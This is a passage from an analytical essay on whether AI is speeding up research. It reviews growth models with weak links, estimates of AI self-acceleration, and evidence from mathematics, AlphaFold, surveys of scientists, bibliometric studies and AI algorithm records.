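| Running AI models (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2–1.3 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Transistors per chip | 5 | – |

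By this measure, research on AI software gets harder much more slowly than research in the economy as a whole. But most of the ranges span 1, so the estimates don't show whether AI software research would accelerate by itself. The value for chips is well above 1, but a better chip design adds AI researchers only after someone manufactures and installs the chips.

### Weak links

The calculations so far assume that AI can do every part of research. If AI makes 80 per cent of the time spent on a project instantaneous, the remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before, and the project goes at most five times faster. If AI does that 80 per cent only ten times faster, the project goes 3.6 times faster. A necessary task that stays slow, and so limits the speed of the whole, is known as a weak link. Even a permanent fivefold increase in research effort would eventually raise total factor productivity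 only 1.7-fold at β = 3.1.

Bazzichi and colleagues summarise a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones as finding that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and set off explosive growth, but that the areas hardest to improve keep growth bounded. In a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate both production and research, but slowly improving human labour holds growth back because tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

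Neither result depends on a shortage of computing power. In these models, machines are capital that the economy can keep accumulating, and a slow experiment is one more task that is hard to automate.

Another 2026 model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The main question is therefore how quickly automation reaches the tasks that limit growth.

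Experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI researcher thinking at superhuman speed still has to wait for chemical reactions and for the results of ever larger experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of progress in a decade, but it also expects the speed-up to be uneven. It expects mathematics, computer science and computational biology to gain more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

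### AI research with a fixed number of computers

Tadepalli applies the same task-based approach to AI research, and asks whether progress could keep accelerating with no new computers or additional human researchers. AI would have to improve in both capability, Tadepalli's term for the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

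In this model, the fivefold limit at 80 per cent automation applies only when research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers can often do more of one kind of work to partly make up for less of another, for example by analysing old data more thoroughly when they can run fewer experiments. Tadepalli measures this flexibility with a number, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions and 0.61 in the baseline. At 0.61, automating 80 per cent of tasks could raise research output up to 62-fold with unlimited AI labour, and about 32-fold with a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour. A small change in an assumption that is hard to check can therefore matter more than the exact share of tasks automated.

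To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the spread of human completion times across METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. This assumes that METR's software and research tasks resemble the rest of AI research, including the parts where success is harder to recognise.

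For progress to keep accelerating, the ratios for capability and efficiency must both exceed 1. Capability's ratio is well above that at 3.45, but efficiency's is only 1.07. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency's ratio fell short. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome.

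The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments and for training new models. It therefore cannot show whether a shortage of computing power for either use would stop the acceleration.

That omission could also affect the efficiency ratio, which Tadepalli calculates by dividing efficiency growth by growth in research effort. Tadepalli measures effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' figures. If that were the better measure of effort, the ratio would be about 0.66 instead of 1.07, and AI progress on a fixed set of computers would slow down.

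## What has AI done to the pace of research so far?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI could worsen the problem Collison and Nielsen described. The yearly number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by every measure they could find, stayed level or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. Their evidence includes the 2018 survey of Nobel-winning discoveries, but they understate the decline physicists reported when they say that old and new work received roughly equal ratings in all three fields.

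Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that science is slowing partly because it produces too many papers. Scientists can read only so many a year, so when thousands more appear, they fall back on those that are already widely cited and overlook papers with unfamiliar ideas. Universities reward what they can count, so a researcher does better with several safe papers than with one risky project that takes years. AI makes papers easier to write, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

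Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble even if overproduction is not the cause. Researchers using older kinds of machine learning had already made errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Accurate predictions can also keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could keep their theory because they added small circles to the planets' paths whenever its predictions drifted. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can find errors too, and they don't expect every field to suffer.

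If they are right, AI should increase the number of papers much faster than the number of important results. Measuring how research productivity has changed also requires measuring effort, including computing.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, papers and important results have both increased sharply. METR counted 377 new combinatorics preprints in January 2026 and 743 in July (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, a collection of discovery records from August 2026).

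*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, comes closest to counting results weighted by importance. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the post, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. Going from at most 31 solutions in 34 years to 32 in six months is at least a 70-fold increase in pace. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

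djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade. There was no sign that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which settle a question but often teach less than a proof.

Counting mentions measures how famous a problem is, though, and a famous problem can be a dead end. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another approach, a set of open problems that mathematicians have sorted into tiers of significance. METR used established lists, such as the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 and the 100 that Ben Green has circulated since 2018. By August people had used AI to settle three problems from five such lists, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists, came later.

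Counts of more obscure problems are harder to interpret. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list, so a rising count can partly reflect better searches of old literature.

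djbinder's count will also have to fall. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months. New problems can take their place, but Terence Tao (2026), one of the most prominent living mathematicians, warns that people are mining the good ones "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent an open problem, such as working out some absurdly distant digit of pi, but most of these would teach us nothing. Tao compares the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. If he is right, part of the surge is a one-off gain from working through a backlog that mathematicians built up over generations.

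In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the computing used to find them would cost "roughly $2,000" at the prices it charges for an existing model. This could mean $2,000 for all ten, but Willison (2026) reads it as under $2,000 for each.

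Even on the more expensive reading, each solution cost as much as a week's pay for a researcher earning $100,000 a year. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without success. If 99 attempts failed for every one that worked, a solution would cost $200,000, or two years of that researcher's pay. That would still be cheap for a problem that had been stuck for ten years. The figure leaves out the cost of training the model and the work of the people who turned the arguments into manuscripts. Research productivity on well-posed problems has very probably risen, but these numbers are not enough to work out by how much.

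### Laboratory science

AlphaFold 2 sped up one step of experimental biology, finding the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called it "a concrete prototype" for how AI may affect discovery. Biologists need to know a protein's shape to understand what it does, and finding one by experiment routinely takes months. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that researchers had determined since the 1970s, then used it to predict some 215 million more without any new experiments.

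In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold's predictions correctly placed about 87 per cent of a protein's building blocks in the hardest category, where earlier winners had typically managed between 30 and 50 per cent. AlphaFold also needed less human data than it was trained on. Researchers who retrained a near-copy of the system on only 10,000 structures got results comparable to those from the full set.

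Output rose more than a thousandfold if we count protein structures. But biologists told Nielsen that nobody would accept a prediction as true on its own, although it can save months of work. A better measure is what biologists did with the predictions.

In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) matched researchers who built on AlphaFold with similar structural biologists who didn't, and compared how the two groups' output changed between 2018 and early 2025. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimentally determined structures to the public database. But individual researchers published only 2.5 per cent more papers, and laboratories 5.1 per cent more. Laboratories that used AlphaFold as part of their method published 11.5 per cent more.

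The gain shrinks at each stage, as one would expect if slower steps elsewhere in the work limit progress. The number of papers is a crude measure, though, and the additional ones may be better. Their authors' citations rose by 8.1 per cent. The proteins also tended to be more unusual, which is evidence against the worry that AI steers researchers toward the same well-studied topics. Effects on medicine are less clear. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but there was no significant difference at the level of researchers or laboratories.

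Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that the people who took up AlphaFold may already have been more innovative or better funded. They measure output per researcher and per laboratory, so their figures don't account for money or computing.

For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

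Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week leaves room for about 20 per cent more work. That gain would make up for roughly four years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues found in the American economy, but it would happen only once unless the savings keep growing. The estimate may also be too high. Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Of the scientists who save time, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

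About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein's function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

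Additional hypotheses can be useful even if they lengthen the queue for testing. A laboratory that can test five ideas a year will do better choosing from fifty than from ten, if it can tell which are promising. The survey doesn't show whether scientists are choosing better, and respondents reported a shift towards safer questions.

### Science as a whole

The largest study covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in Nature, compared work that uses AI with work that doesn't. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who don't, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026). The review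 also reports that, with AI, the range of topics scientists study shrinks by 4.63 per cent and engagement between scientists falls by 22 per cent.

This appears to match what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but productive scientists with large teams and plenty of data have more reason to use AI and more money to spend on it. The threefold difference between users and non-users therefore doesn't mean that AI tripled anyone's output.

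Scientists who publish more are also more likely to count as AI users by chance, which can add to the difference. Suppose each paper has a one in twenty chance of using AI, and a scientist counts as a user after a single such paper. Someone with three papers then has a 14 per cent chance of counting as a user, and someone with thirty has a 79 per cent chance, even if AI helps neither of them. Any comparison of users with non-users has to correct for this.

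The AlphaFold study, which matched scientists and followed them over time, found a gain of 2.5 per cent per researcher. One specialised tool should have a smaller effect than AI in general, but the gap between 2.5 per cent and 202 per cent is large enough to suggest that selection explains much of the larger figure. Castellacci and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, which linked language models to increases in output of 24 to 89 per cent, depending on the field and the author's background. The same analysis found that more complex writing, once a sign of better work, now tends to accompany weaker papers.

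The narrowing of topics raises the same difficulty. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists in those areas adopt it first, and their papers would cluster there anyway. AI may also add to the clustering. Song and colleagues, whom the review also cites, found that leading models from four companies make errors in chemistry and physics with correlations above 0.8, so scientists who consult competing models may get the same wrong suggestion. However, a drop of 4.63 per cent is small, and concentrating on fewer topics would speed up progress if they were the most promising ones.

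Most of the period Hao and colleagues studied came before today's language models, and their analysis of recent tools is preliminary. Newer data will be hard to interpret because few authors disclose their use of AI. Only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts mention a language model, so many AI users would be counted as non-users, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that bad papers are multiplying. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found one invented reference per 2,828 papers in 2023 and one per 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that individual scientists have gained from AI, but that the evidence does not show science as a whole speeding up. They wrote in July 2026, before most of the results in djbinder's count.

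### AI research

Software research should be among the first fields to speed up, because computers can quickly check some of its results. METR found a sharp rise in the number of security flaws discovered. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, flaws rated above low severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. But METR says people may simply be spending far more on the search. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in computing credits for finding and fixing flaws.

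Public records of progress in algorithms, which are closer to the research that improves AI itself, showed no clear acceleration by August.

| Problem | Measure of progress | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small language model (nanoGPT) | Time to reach a set score on fixed hardware | About 700 times faster since 2019; five contributions credited to AI, with a small share of the gain |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Time to reach 94% accuracy on one chip | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, not unusual for this contest |
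| Stockfish chess program | Playing strength on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi optimisation software | Speed on a fixed set of problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| Multiplying large matrices | Proved limit on how fast the work grows with matrix size | Almost no change since 2010; no AI contribution |

METR found this puzzling, because in January 2026 researchers using a simple model and very little computing had set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. But a published improvement can also have a small effect. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important part of the software that trains Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. That part must therefore have taken up only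 about a twentieth of the training time.

Anthropic has published a much larger number. Its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per person per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That much more code need not improve AI 45 times as much, because some of it may be tests, or longer ways of doing what a few careful lines did before.

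The figure also counts only engineers as research effort, while the measure Bloom and colleagues use includes money spent on running AI. If an engineer who costs $500,000 a year uses $1.5 million of computing, together they count as four engineers, and a 45-fold rise in code per engineer becomes an 11-fold rise per unit of effort.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, comes closer to measuring results. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. One jump is not enough to show a lasting acceleration, and nothing in the index so far resembles the 45-fold rise in code.

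The index measures the rate of progress but not the effort behind it. Its scores also rise when companies train larger models, even if their researchers have no new ideas. Dividing by effort would not show whether research productivity has fallen, either. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year by Tadepalli's figures, so a steady 14 points a year would mean that points per researcher fell by more than half every year. But nobody has shown that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. If later points are worth much more, research productivity could have held steady or risen. The answer for Moore's law similarly depends on whether one counts transistors or percentage growth.
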